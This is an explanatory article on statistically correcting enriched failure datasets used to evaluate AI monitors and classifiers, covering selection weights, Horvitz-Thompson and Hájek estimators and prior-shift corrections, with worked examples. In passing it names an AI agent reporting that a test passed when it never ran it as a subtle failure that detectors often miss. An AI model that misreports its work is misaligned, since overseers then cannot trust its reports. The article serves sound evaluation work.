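# Correcting enriched failure data: selection by label, by features or by a detector's flag

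## How failure data come to be enriched and what that distorts

A publicly deployed chat assistant or coding agent can produce millions of outputs a month, but only a small fraction are harmful, deceptive or otherwise unacceptable. Developers need many of these failures to train and test overseers, meaning the classifiers, monitors and review teams that are supposed to catch them. They therefore enrich their datasets, deliberately selecting examples so that failures make up a larger share than they do in ordinary use. Enrichment makes a dataset useful but unrepresentative, so a figure computed on it, such as a failure rate or the share of failures that a monitor catches, can be far from the figure in deployment. Statisticians know several ways to correct this distortion, but each works for some ways of selecting examples and gives wrong answers for others.

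### Why a random sample runs short

The obvious alternative is to draw outputs at random and have someone review them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give an idea of how far that gets. They measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 misbehaved in ChatGPT traffic of March 2026. Disallowed sexual content turned up in 110.2 of every 100,000 assistant turns, graphic violence in 13.7 and extremist content in 4.6. Someone who read 10,000 turns picked at random would expect about eleven cases of sexual content, one or two of violence, and more likely than not no extremism at all. For the rarest failures even enormous samples are too small: as Williams and colleagues point out, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear among 1 million. (The chance is about one in ten.)

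Their own sample for GPT-5.4 contained roughly 700,000 conversations, and a model, GPT-5 Thinking, labelled them. People could not read anywhere near that many long transcripts.

In a hypothetical example, an assistant produces 1,000,000 transcripts in a month, and 2,000 of them are failures. Half of the failures are overt, meaning any attentive reader would spot them. The other half are subtle, such as an agent reporting that a test passed when it never ran the test. A detector, meaning any classifier, monitor or model-based judge that scores outputs for possible failure, scores all the month's transcripts and flags those above a threshold.

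| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt failures | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Subtle failures | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Harmless transcripts | 9,980 | 988,020 | 998,000 |
| All transcripts | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

The flag is the detector's prediction that a transcript is a failure, and the label records whether the trusted review judged it to be one. The two often differ, since about 91% of flagged transcripts are harmless and the detector's recall, the share of all true failures that it flags, is 50%.

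The same million transcripts also divide by type of task. Of these, 100,000 are agentic, meaning the model uses tools and works through many steps on its own, and 1,100 of them are failures. The other 900,000 are ordinary chats, with 900 failures. The failure rate is therefore 1.1% for agentic transcripts and 0.1% for chats.

Suppose the reviewers have time to read 2,000 transcripts. A random sample of that size will contain about four failures. If it contains exactly four, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.5%, a tenfold range. Recall is even harder to estimate, because it is calculated only from the failures in the sample. To estimate a recall of 50% to within ten percentage points, the team needs about 96 failures, which means reading about 48,000 transcripts.

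### Three ways to enrich

The target population is all the outputs that a claim is meant to cover, which in the example are all transcripts of the month. Each transcript has features x, which are everything the developer has on record about it except the verdict, such as the type of task, the length and the tools the model called. The label y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The selection indicator s is 1 if the transcript entered the reviewed dataset and 0 if it did not.

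One way to enrich failure data is to select by label, keeping most of the labelled failures and discarding most of the labelled harmless cases. Amos Storkey discusses this as a response to imbalanced data in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues). The usual reason, which he gives, is that a training set with natural proportions and enough rare cases might be too large to compute with, and the common class is easy to characterise without most of its examples. Selection by label reduces computation but not reviewing, since someone must label the examples first.

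A team can also oversample risky kinds of input, for instance by taking equal numbers of agentic transcripts and chats even though chats are nine times as common. The team does not need labels in advance, but it does need a recorded feature to select on and some idea of where failures concentrate. Survey statisticians do the same when they oversample a stratum that has a disproportionate effect on their result.

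The third method is to review only what a detector flags. Much of the monitoring of deployed systems works this way for reasons of cost and privacy. According to the trade outlet IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents has access to full conversation histories, but human reviewers get only the interactions that appear problematic. Such a system collects only the failures that its detector can find.

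### What the selection changes

Enrichment can distort three quantities: the failure rate, P(y = 1); the chance of failure given the input, P(y = 1 | x); and the mix of failure types (in the example, the share of failures that are subtle). Which ones it distorts depends on which of the three methods is used.

If a team selects by label, keeping all 2,000 failures and 2,000 randomly chosen harmless transcripts, the failure rate rises from 0.2% to 50%. The rate within each task type also rises, to about 85% for agentic transcripts and 33% for chats. But half of the failures are still subtle, as in the population.

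Suppose a dataset combines 10,000 agentic transcripts and 10,000 chats, each drawn at random within its type. It will hold about 120 failures, a rate of 0.6%, which is three times the true rate. The failure rate within each type is still correct, at 1.1% for agentic transcripts and 0.1% for chats. The mix of kinds of failure may be distorted even though the transcripts were not selected by kind. If agentic failures are more often subtle than chat failures, the dataset will contain too large a share of subtle ones.

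Reviewing all 10,980 flagged transcripts finds 1,000 failures, a rate of 9.1%. Only one in ten of these failures is subtle, compared with one in two failures in the population. Flagging also distorts the failure rate by task type. Every flagged transcript is either agentic or a chat, so at least one of these groups must have a failure rate of 9.1% or more among flagged transcripts, while the true rates are 1.1% and 0.1%.

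Real enriched sets show distortions of this size. OpenAI publishes results on Challenging Prompts, a collection of prompts from real use that had previously induced misbehaviour. In figures compiled by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4's unsafe rate on these prompts was 16.9% for violence and 6.7% for sexual content. In ordinary traffic the order was reversed, with sexual content about eight times as frequent as violence. Williams and colleagues also tried to estimate production rates from scores on the collection, by fitting the relationship between the two in earlier models separately for each category. For harassment the estimate was 47.6 per 100,000 turns, fairly close to the real rate of 63.4, but for non-violent wrongdoing it was 0.7 against a real rate of 11.4. Some large errors were to be expected because each fit used only three earlier models, but the method also didn't account for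 each prompt's chance of entering the collection.

### Training and evaluation

How much this distortion matters depends on what the data are for. Training data are enriched so that they contain enough failures for the classifier to learn what failures look like, and a wrong failure rate may do little harm to that. Storkey notes that practitioners often skip the correction, out of naivety or because the classifier appears to perform better without it. He adds that they then implicitly claim that the imbalance they introduced happens to match the relative importance of false alarms and true detections.

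Correction can make a trained model worse. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, trained models to predict smoking status on 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested them on 9,000 others whose age distribution could differ. When the ages differed, giving more weight to training examples of the ages common in the test group improved a simple linear model but hurt gradient boosting, a more flexible method, which needed the correction less and was made worse by the extra variance from unequal weights.

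Evaluation leaves less latitude, because an evaluation result is a claim about the target population. On the balanced dataset of 4,000 transcripts, the detector flags 1,000 of the failures and about 20 of the harmless cases, so its precision, the share of its flags that are true failures, is 98%. In deployment its precision is 9%, although nothing is wrong with the labels or the detector. A team that staffed its review queue based on the first figure would get far more false alarms than it expected. The same balanced dataset does give the correct recall, which is 50%.

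### Prior shift, covariate shift and what causes them

In machine learning, the standard definitions of the two simplest ways a dataset can differ from its target depend on the direction of causation, a condition that many writers leave out. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) first sorts problems by this direction. In an X→Y problem the features cause the label, as when a credit card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. In a Y→X problem the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms.

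Covariate shift, on their definition, appears only in X→Y problems: P(x) differs between dataset and target while P(y | x) stays the same. Prior probability shift, also known as label shift, appears only in Y→X problems: P(y) differs while P(x | y) stays the same. (Their concluding remarks state prior shift with P(y | x) unchanged. That is a slip, and the formal definition in the body of the paper is the one to use.)

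Other authors use the same equations without specifying the causal direction. The preface to the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues defines covariate shift by the distributions alone, although Storkey's chapter in the same book is careful about causation. Dockès and colleagues define both covariate shift and prior shift by the distributions alone. They name case-control studies as a frequent source of prior shift. These studies are enriched by label, because researchers choose the proportions of patients and healthy people they recruit.

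Does the causal condition matter for failure data? With AI transcripts the arrow mostly runs from features to label, since the task comes before the failure and the reviewer's verdict depends on the transcript. Taken literally, the definitions of Moreno-Torres and colleagues then rule out prior shift. A dataset enriched by label would land among the leftover cases in which P(x) and P(y | x) both change, and these they consider impossible to solve. For deliberate enrichment that is much too pessimistic. The direction of causation is a guide to what stays fixed when the world changes of its own accord. When a person did the selecting, the selection rule itself supplies that information. By Bayes' rule,

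P(x | y, s = 1) = P(s = 1 | x, y) · P(x | y) / P(s = 1 | y).

If the chance of selection depends only on the label y, the two selection terms cancel and P(x | y) is unchanged, whichever way causation runs. Exchanging x and y in the calculation shows that selection on the features x alone leaves P(y | x) unchanged. The equations are therefore enough to define both kinds of shift in enriched data. In prior shift, the class proportions differ but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs differs but the chance of failure given the input stays the same.

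A third term, sample selection bias, causes more confusion. Storkey lists it as one of several types of shift, and some authors have used it as a synonym for covariate shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues object that it is a cause of shift, not a type of shift, and their usage is more helpful. It means that examples had unequal chances of entering the dataset, and the resulting shift depends on what determined those chances. If selection s is independent of both the features x and the label y, there is no shift. If s depends only on x, the result can be covariate shift; if it depends only on y, the result can be prior shift. If it depends on both, several things can change together, including the relation between features and labels.

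Whether selection by a detector's flag counts as selection by features depends on what x includes. If x includes everything the detector read, the flag is a function of x, and selecting by flag is a special case of selecting by features. If x is only the type of task, the flag carries further information about the label, so selecting by flag changes P(y | x). Dockès and colleagues simulate a similar case in medicine, where a model estimates the volume of a tumour from a scan. Discarding scans because of how the image looks leaves the relation between image and volume intact. Discarding patients who received a low dose of contrast agent changes that relation, because the dose affects the image and is not among the features. The same transcripts with the same flags can therefore need different treatment depending on what the developer recorded about them.

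## Weighting each example by its chance of selection

The developer most needs to record each transcript's selection probability, which is the chance it had of entering the dataset. The transcript's selection weight is one divided by that probability, sometimes rescaled by a constant. If a team reviews one chat in every 90, each reviewed chat gets a weight of 90, because it represents itself and 89 others. Survey statisticians also interpret the weight as the number of population units that a sampled unit represents, as Strief and Meeden explain in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*.

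Every correction for enrichment is a version of weighting each example by its chance of selection, an idea much older than machine learning. Zhao (2026), in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference*, traces it to Hansen and Hurwitz, who suggested in 1943 that kinds of unit less likely to be observed should count for more. Horvitz and Thompson (1952) then formalized it in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*.

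### The identity and its proof

Give each selected example the weight

w(x, y) = P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, y).

The numerator is the share of the target population that entered the dataset. It is the same for every example and only scales the weights so that they average 1. Let g(x, y) be any quantity a team might want to average over transcripts. Its average is the failure rate if g is the label y, and the error rate if g is 1 when a classifier errs and 0 otherwise. The weighted average of g over the dataset equals, in expectation, the plain average of g over the target population.

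The proof starts from the average that the team can compute, which runs over selected examples only. It is a sum over every possible pair of features and label, with each pair counted according to how common it is in the dataset:

E[w · g | s = 1] = Σ w(x, y) · g(x, y) · P(x, y | s = 1).

Bayes' rule connects how common a pair is in the dataset with how common it is in the target population:

P(x, y | s = 1) = P(s = 1 | x, y) · P(x, y) / P(s = 1).

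Substituting this into the sum, and writing the weight out in full, gives

Σ [P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, y)] · g(x, y) · [P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1)] · P(x, y).

The second bracket is the distortion that selection introduced. The first bracket, the weight, is its reciprocal. They cancel and leave

Σ g(x, y) · P(x, y) = E[g],

which is the average over the target population. The cancellation requires P(s = 1 | x, y) to be above zero for every pair that occurs in the target, since a pair with no chance of selection never appears in the first sum.

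*Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) derives this general version. It first weights each example by the ratio of its probability in the target to its probability in the dataset, and shows that the expected weighted error then equals the true error. It then uses Bayes' rule to rewrite the ratio as P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x, y). The paper's definition of the weighted error omits a factor of 1/m, for m examples, that the proof uses.

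Zadrozny (2004) proved the older version, for selection by features, in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*. The proof covers the average loss of a classifier and uses the weight P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x), which has no label in the denominator. The steps are the same until the end, where a factor of P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1 | x) remains. This factor equals 1 only because she assumes that selection does not depend on the label once the features are known. When that assumption fails, the factor stays in the sum. If reviewers pick failures twice as often as harmless transcripts with the same features, each failure counts almost double, so the estimated failure rate is almost double the true rate.

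The dataset of 10,000 agentic transcripts and 10,000 chats can be used to check the weighting. An agentic transcript had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, a chat had a 1 in 90 chance, and 1 in 50 of all transcripts were selected. Dividing the overall chance by the chance for each type gives weights of 0.2 for agentic transcripts and 1.8 for chats. The dataset should hold about 110 agentic failures and 10 chat failures, which count as 22 and 18 after weighting. The weighted total is 40 failures in 20,000, or 0.2%, which matches the true rate.

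Zadrozny ran a similar check on records of charity donors. She selected people in the lower four income groups with probability 0.3 and people in the upper four with probability 0.9, and repeated the draw 1,000 times. Richer people gave more, so the unweighted average of the selected donations was consistently too high. The weighted averages centred on 15.62, the mean for the full set of donors, but varied slightly more from draw to draw.

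She also gives a reason why uncorrected data harm training less than they harm evaluation. Some learning methods, including logistic regression, approach the right answer even without weights when the data were selected by features, provided that the model is correct and the data are plentiful.

### What selection can depend on

Zadrozny divides selection into the four cases described earlier and gives three of them the names statisticians use for missing data.

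1. Selection is independent of both x and y. In missing-data terms the rest of the population is *missing completely at random*.
2. Selection depends on x only, so P(s | x, y) = P(s | x). This is *missing at random*, an unfortunate name, because the selection may be far from random. It means that the label makes no further difference once the features are known.
3. Selection depends on y only, so P(s | x, y) = P(s | y). Zadrozny offers no missing-data name for this case.
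4. Selection depends on both. This is *not missing at random*.

The gap at selection by label exists because a team that deliberately thins out its harmless transcripts has already seen the labels of everything it discards, so no label is missing. If nobody knows the labels of the examples left out, selection by label also counts as *not missing at random*.

For selection that depends on both features and label, Zadrozny is blunt: one "cannot hope to learn a mapping from features to labels" from the selected sample alone. Her remedy is an extra recorded variable, x_s, that controls selection, so that

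P(s = 1 | x_s, x, y) = P(s = 1 | x_s).

The proof above works unchanged if each example is the triple (x, y, x_s) and the weight is P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | x_s). A detector's flag can serve as x_s, so a team that has kept the flags can correct for selection by flag even when x is only the type of task.

Zadrozny needs x_s for every example, including those left out, because she expects to estimate the selection probabilities by training a model to predict which examples entered the dataset. A team that recorded the probabilities when it made the selection needs them only for the examples it kept.

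Zadrozny recommends including every variable that influenced selection among the classifier's inputs, even those with no direct effect on the outcome, because selection then depends on x alone. Dockès and colleagues add that if a variable predicts selection but is independent of both the features and the outcome, using it makes the weights more variable without removing any bias. Suppose a team reviews twice as many transcripts on Mondays as on Fridays, and the two days' transcripts are alike in every respect. Weights with or without the day of the week are then both valid, but the weights without it give steadier estimates. In practice a team seldom knows that two days' traffic is alike, so it is safer to record the variable and decide later whether to use it.

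### Which weight each kind of selection permits

Sometimes a team does not have the selection probabilities but does know how the mix of examples changed. If selection depends only on the label, Bayes' rule gives P(y | s = 1) = P(s = 1 | y) · P(y) / P(s = 1). Rearranged, this is

P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 | y) = P(y) / P(y | s = 1).

The weight for class y is its share of the target population divided by its share of the dataset, P(y) / P(y | s = 1). Replacing y with the features x gives P(x) / P(x | s = 1), and replacing it with a detector's flag d gives P(d) / P(d | s = 1). *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) lists the label ratio as the usual weight for target shift (also called prior shift) and the feature ratio as the usual weight for covariate shift.

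Failures make up 0.2% of the month's transcripts and 50% of the balanced dataset of 2,000 failures and 2,000 harmless transcripts, so each failure gets a weight of 0.2 / 50, or 0.004. Each harmless transcript gets 99.8 / 50, or about 2. For selection by flag, suppose a team reviews one in ten flagged transcripts and one in a thousand of the others. The resulting dataset has about 1,098 flagged and 989 unflagged transcripts. Flagged transcripts are 1.1% of the month's transcripts and 53% of the dataset, so each gets a weight of about 0.02, while each unflagged transcript gets 2.09.

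| What drove selection | What stays unchanged | Valid weight | What the team must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | Everything | 1 | That selection was random |
| Label y | P(x given y): what failures and harmless cases look like | P(y) / P(y given s = 1) | The failure rate in the target population |
| Recorded features x | P(y given x): the failure rate for each kind of input | P(x) / P(x given s = 1) | The mix of inputs in the target population; no labels outside the dataset |
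| Detector's flag d | P(x, y given d): what flagged and unflagged outputs contain | P(d) / P(d given s = 1) | Each example's flag, and the share of the target population that the detector flagged |
| Features and label together, by a recorded rule | Neither P(x given y) nor P(y given x) in general | P(s = 1) / P(s = 1 given x, y) | The selection probability of each selected example |
| A process that nobody recorded | Nothing the team can rely on | None without further assumptions | More than the dataset contains |

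Dockès and colleagues likewise advise working out how selection happened before choosing a correction. Each ratio in the table is valid for its own row but can be badly wrong in another. A weight of one divided by the selection probability is valid in every row where the probabilities are known and above zero, whatever type of shift the selection caused.

Suppose a team keeps every agentic failure, half of the chat failures, one in 100 harmless agentic transcripts and one in 1,000 harmless chats. The dataset then holds about 1,100 agentic failures, 450 chat failures, 989 harmless agentic transcripts and 899 harmless chats. This selection has changed both the failure rate within each type of task and the mix of failures. Moreno-Torres and colleagues regard shifts of this sort as impossible to solve, and this one would be impossible to solve if the team didn't know the selection probabilities.

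- Weighting by features puts the failure rate at 35%, when the true rate is 0.2%.
- Weighting by label gets the failure rate right, but only because the team had to supply it. The agentic share of failures comes out at 71% instead of 55%.
- Weighting by one over the selection probability counts the agentic failures once and the chat failures twice. That gives 1,100 + 900 = 2,000 failures, of which 55% are agentic, and both figures are correct.

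### Dividing by the population size or by the sum of the weights

With weights in hand, a team still has to choose what to divide by. Write π for an example's selection probability and N for the size of the target population. Datta and Polson (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting*, set out the two standard choices:

Horvitz–Thompson estimate = (sum of y / π over the selected examples) / N

Hájek estimate = (sum of y / π over the selected examples) / (sum of 1 / π over the same examples)

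The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides by the true population size, N. It is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the samples the team might have drawn equals the true value. The Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights, which is an estimate of N, and is only approximately unbiased.

In a hypothetical population of 100 transcripts, 20 are agentic and 80 are chats. Eight of the agentic transcripts are failures and all the chats are harmless, so the true failure rate is 8%. A team selects each transcript for review independently, with probability 1/5 if it is agentic and 1/80 if it is a chat. On average, the team would review four agentic transcripts and one chat, but in this draw it gets three agentic transcripts and two chats.

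| Transcript | Type | Selection probability | Weight | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agentic | 1/5 | 5 | Failure |
| B | Agentic | 1/5 | 5 | Failure |
| C | Agentic | 1/5 | 5 | Harmless |
| D | Chat | 1/80 | 80 | Harmless |
| E | Chat | 1/80 | 80 | Harmless |

The failures have a total weight of 10, and all five transcripts have a total weight of 175. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the failure rate is 10/100, or 10%, and the Hájek estimate is 10/175, or 5.7%. Both are about two percentage points from the true 8%. But the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the harmless share is 165/100, or 165%, while the Hájek estimate is 94%, close to the true 92%.

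The impossible figure comes from the extra chat. *Worth Weighting?* (Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) explains that when a sample happens to contain too many units of a rarely selected kind, their large weights inflate the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, even if every unit has the same value. Dividing by the sampled units' total weight removes this problem.

A parable by the statistician Debabrata Basu, retold by Datta and Polson, gives an extreme example of this. A circus owner wants the total weight of his 50 elephants but will weigh only one. His statistician selects Sambo, an elephant of representative size, with probability 99/100 and divides the remaining 1/100 equally among the other 49, so each has probability 1/4,900. If Sambo is selected, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If Jumbo, the biggest, is selected, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's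 weight. The estimates average to the true total over all possible draws, but each one is far too low or far too high. The Hájek estimate is 50 times the weight of whichever elephant is selected.

Textbooks tend to recommend the Hájek estimate over the Horvitz–Thompson estimate. Datta and Polson, following Särndal and colleagues, say it has lower variance when values lie close to the population mean, when the sample size varies, or when large values go with small selection probabilities. In enriched failure data, the last condition is reversed, because failures have the value 1 and are more likely to be selected. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of a failure rate uses only the weights of the failures, which enrichment keeps small, whereas the Hájek estimate also depends on how many heavily weighted harmless cases were drawn. In the example above, about 37% of draws contain no chat, and the Hájek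 estimate then reflects only the agentic failure rate, 40%.

This problem shrinks as samples grow. Miratrix and colleagues approximate the bias of the Hájek estimator as minus the covariance between values and weights, divided by the expected sample size. Enriched failures have low weights, so the covariance is negative and the estimator tends to overstate the failure rate. With 10,000 transcripts in the same proportions and an expected 500 reviews, the formula gives an overstatement of about 0.05 percentage points on a true rate of 8%.

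Evidence from another field suggests that neither choice is better on every measure. *Approximate Design-Based Intervals for Downsampled Cross-Sectional Market Aggregates* (2026) compares the two on financial data with a known total. When the sample kept 5% of the Hong Kong data, the Horvitz–Thompson intervals contained the true value 91.5% of the time, against 84.9% for Hájek, but the mean absolute error of Horvitz–Thompson was roughly twice as large throughout. Datta and Polson describe a compromise by Trotter and Tukey, which divides by a blend of N and the sum of the weights, and a recent version by Khan and Ugander that sets the blend from the data.

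For failure data, a team often doesn't have to choose between Horvitz–Thompson and Hájek. If it draws a fixed number from each group and knows how large each group is, the weights add up to N and the two estimates are identical. In the balanced dataset, for example, 2,000 failures with weight 1 and 2,000 harmless transcripts with weight 499 add up to 1,000,000. N also cancels in recall, which is the weighted number of flagged failures divided by the weighted number of all failures. If the team knows only relative probabilities, for instance that agentic transcripts were nine times as likely to enter as chats, it has to use Hájek, because the unknown constant in the weights cancels in Hájek but not in Horvitz–Thompson.

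### Three conditions

Both estimators require the team to know the selection probabilities, which may depend on anything, including the label. If reviewers opened whatever looked interesting, the team has to estimate the probabilities, and errors in them carry over to the result. The probabilities are hardest to estimate for user reports and red-team finds.

Every example in the target population must also have a selection probability above zero, a requirement called positivity. Dockès and colleagues illustrate it with a heart-failure dataset that includes only men, which no weighting can make representative of women. Similarly, if a team never reviews unflagged transcripts, no weighting can make its reviewed sample represent them.

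Finally, the probability must cover every stage between the target population and the finished dataset. In surveys, as Miratrix and colleagues point out, a person's overall probability is the chance of being sampled multiplied by the chance of responding once sampled. Sampled transcripts can likewise go unreviewed because they time out, get lost or are too long to finish. Suppose the team with 10,000 agentic transcripts and 10,000 chats reviews all the chats but only half of the agentic transcripts, regardless of which are failures. An agentic transcript's chance of entering the dataset is now 1/10 × 1/2 = 1/20, so its weight should be 20. If the team keeps the planned weight of 10, the 55 agentic failures it finds count as 550, although the month had 1,100. Its Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the failure rate falls from 0.2% to 0.145%, and its Hájek estimate to 0.153%.

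## Enrichment by label

Suppose a team already has a trusted label for every transcript from one month and wants a smaller dataset. It keeps a random 25% of the failures and a random 1.5% of the harmless transcripts. The month had 2,000 failures and 998,000 harmless transcripts, so the dataset has about 500 failures and 14,970 harmless transcripts. Failures make up 3.2% of the dataset, compared with 0.2% of the month's transcripts.

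The team knows both selection probabilities, so it could give each failure a weight of 4 and each harmless transcript a weight of 66.7. Because it selected by label, it could instead use a single number to correct a classifier's output on any transcript, including new ones, without retraining.

### What survives the selection

Selection by label leaves P(x | y) unchanged, so the team can estimate any quantity that concerns only one class directly from the dataset. The detector flags about 250 of the 500 failures, which gives the correct recall of 50%. It flags about 150 of the 14,970 harmless transcripts, which gives the correct false-positive rate (the share of harmless transcripts that it flags) of 1%. With 500 failures, the recall estimate has a margin of error of about four percentage points. A random sample would need 250,000 transcripts to contain that many failures.

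Enrichment by label changes P(y | x), the chance of failure given the input. Of the 400 flagged transcripts in the dataset, 250 are failures, so a flagged transcript seems to have a 62.5% chance of being a failure. Among all flagged transcripts from the month, the chance is 9.1%. The failure rate of every other group is inflated in the same way.

| Group | Failures kept | Harmless kept | Failure rate in the dataset | Failure rate in the month |
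|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 250 | 150 | 62.5% | 9.1% |
| Not flagged | 250 | 14,820 | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Agentic | 275 | 1,484 | 15.6% | 1.1% |
| Chats | 225 | 13,486 | 1.6% | 0.1% |

### The correction

Write r₁ for the share of failures that the team keeps (0.25) and r₀ for the share of harmless transcripts (0.015). Bayes' rule gives the chance of each label within the dataset:

P(y = 1 | x, s = 1) = r₁ · P(y = 1 | x) / P(s = 1 | x)

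P(y = 0 | x, s = 1) = r₀ · P(y = 0 | x) / P(s = 1 | x)

Dividing the first line by the second removes the common denominator and leaves the odds of failure, meaning the chance of failure divided by the chance of no failure:

odds in the dataset = (r₁ / r₀) · odds in the target population.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log-odds in the target population = log-odds in the dataset + ln(r₀ / r₁).

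Here the constant is ln(0.015 / 0.25), or −2.81. For a flagged transcript, the odds in the dataset are 250 to 150, so the log odds are 0.51. Adding −2.81 gives −2.30, which corresponds to odds of 0.10 and a probability of 9.1%. Since r₀ and r₁ do not depend on x, the same constant corrects 15.6% to 1.1% for agentic transcripts and 1.6% to 0.1% for chats.

The published versions use class shares instead of selection probabilities. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the result for two classes. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give it for any number of classes and already call it well known:

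P(y | x) = [P(y) / P(y | s = 1)] · P(y | x, s = 1) / (the same product summed over all classes).

With two classes, this is the same correction. The odds of failure are 0.0020 in the month and 0.0334 in the dataset. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.06, which is also 0.015 / 0.25.

### Scores and thresholds

If a classifier's scores are probabilities of failure learned from the enriched dataset, the constant can be used to correct each score. A score of 50% becomes 5.7%, 90% becomes 35%, and 99% becomes 86%. Dockès and colleagues note that the correction may matter little when the classes are well separated. This is consistent with the small change at extreme scores, where 99.99% falls only to 99.8%.

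Adding a constant to every log-odds value doesn't change the ranking of transcripts, so a team that only wants to read the 500 most suspicious can skip the correction. A team that escalates every transcript above a fixed probability needs it. Suppose a missed failure is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so that escalating a transcript is worthwhile when its chance of failure is at least 5%. That chance corresponds to a score of 47% on the enriched scale. If the team skips the correction and escalates every transcript that scores at least 5%, it will escalate some whose real chance of failure is as low as 0.3%.

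This correction assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities on the enriched data. Elkan points out that naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent within each class, tend to rank examples correctly but give probabilities far too close to 0 or 1, and adding a constant to the log-odds does not fix that. Subtracting 2.81 would also be a mistake for a language model prompted to act as a judge, because the model never learned from the enriched dataset and its raw scores do not reflect that dataset's failure rate. The team would first have to fit a mapping from scores to labels on the enriched data, then correct the mapping's output.

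### Finding the failure rate in the target population

A team that recorded r₀ and r₁ can correct for enrichment in the month it sampled. If it has lost those records, or wants to use the classifier in a later month, it needs the failure rate of the target population, which the enriched dataset does not contain. The rare-events routine in Zelig, a statistics package documented by Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, takes the population's true failure rate as either a single value or a lower and an upper bound. Without this input, the routine does not correct for enrichment.

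The direct way to get the rate is a random audit. Dockès and colleagues say that class shares can often be estimated precisely from few examples, but that advice suits common diseases better than rare failures. If an audit of 2,000 transcripts finds four failures, the interval for the failure rate is 0.05% to 0.5%, which gives a 2.4% to 20% chance that a flagged transcript is a failure. This range is wide, but still far better than 62.5%. In *Shift Happens*, Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021) found something similar for a related family of adjustments, which change a classifier's predictions until their average matches the known class shares. Adjustments based on approximate shares usually still improved the predictions, depending on the size of the shift and the precision of the shares.

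It is tempting to avoid the audit and infer the failure rate from the detector's flags. If π is the failure rate, then

share flagged = recall · π + false-positive rate · (1 − π),

and solving for π gives

π = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

The detector flagged 1.098% of the month's transcripts, so π = (1.098 − 1) / (50 − 1), or 0.2%, which is correct. But the calculation depends on a difference of about 0.1 percentage points between the flag rate and the false-positive rate. The team estimates the false-positive rate from 14,970 harmless transcripts, with a standard error of 0.08 points. That error alone gives π a 95% interval from below zero to about 0.5%, so this method is no better than reading 2,000 random transcripts, and it requires more assumptions.

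Saerens and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses the scores. It starts from the failure rate in the training data, corrects every score with it, takes the average of the corrected scores as the new failure rate, and repeats until the rate stops changing. They trained a neural network on equal numbers of two artificial classes and tested it on sets with other proportions. When the true share of the first class was 20%, their procedure estimated 21.4% and the count-based method 24.2%. At a true share of 10%, the estimates were 14.7% and 18.1%. Errors of several percentage points are tolerable for classes of that size, but they would be much larger than a failure rate of 0.2%.

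### When the mix within a class changes

The constant changes the balance between failures and harmless transcripts. It can't change which failures or which harmless transcripts are in the dataset. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, gives a general formula that shows what is missing. For two classes it amounts to

log-odds in the target population = log-odds in the dataset + constant + ln h₁(x) − ln h₀(x),

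where h₁(x) is how much more common the input x is among failures in the target population than among failures in the dataset, and h₀(x) is the same ratio for harmless transcripts. Random selection within each class makes both ratios 1, and the last two terms vanish. Otherwise the correction differs from one transcript to the next.

Elkan warns that a non-random choice of which examples to drop can introduce bias if it is correlated with some property of the examples. For example, if a team drops the longest harmless transcripts to save reading time, and long transcripts set off more false alarms, the dataset will understate the false-positive rate.

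The mix of failures can also change after the selection. Suppose subtle failures rise from 1,000 to 3,000 the next month while overt ones stay at 1,000. The detector still catches 90% of overt failures and 10% of subtle ones, so its recall falls to 30%. Even if an audit measures the new failure rate of 0.4% exactly, the correction gives a 16.7% chance of failure given a flag, when the true chance is 10.8%. The calculation from the share flagged does worse, because it estimates a failure rate of 0.24% when the true rate has doubled to 0.4%.

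González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, describe the same problem in plankton counts, where ecologists group many species into a few classes and a class often grows because one hidden species has multiplied. They observe that labelling the species separately would reduce the problem to ordinary prior shift. For the example month, that means treating overt failures, subtle failures and harmless transcripts as three classes. The formula of Saerens and colleagues then gives the correct 10.8%, but the audit has to estimate the rates of overt and subtle failures separately, which requires reading more transcripts.

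### How methods built for prior shift fare under other shifts

González and colleagues also measured how much a wrong assumption harms quantification, the task of estimating what share of a set of unlabelled examples belongs to a class. They trained a classifier on 5,000 Amazon reviews to tell favourable from unfavourable ones, then applied six methods that used it to estimate the share of favourable reviews in samples of 500.

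Two of the methods do not adjust for prior shift. *Classify and count* reports the share that the classifier marks as favourable, and its probabilistic version averages the scores. Each has an adjusted counterpart that solves the equation for π given above. DyS finds the blend of favourable and unfavourable score distributions that best matches the new scores. SLD is the iterative procedure of Saerens and colleagues.

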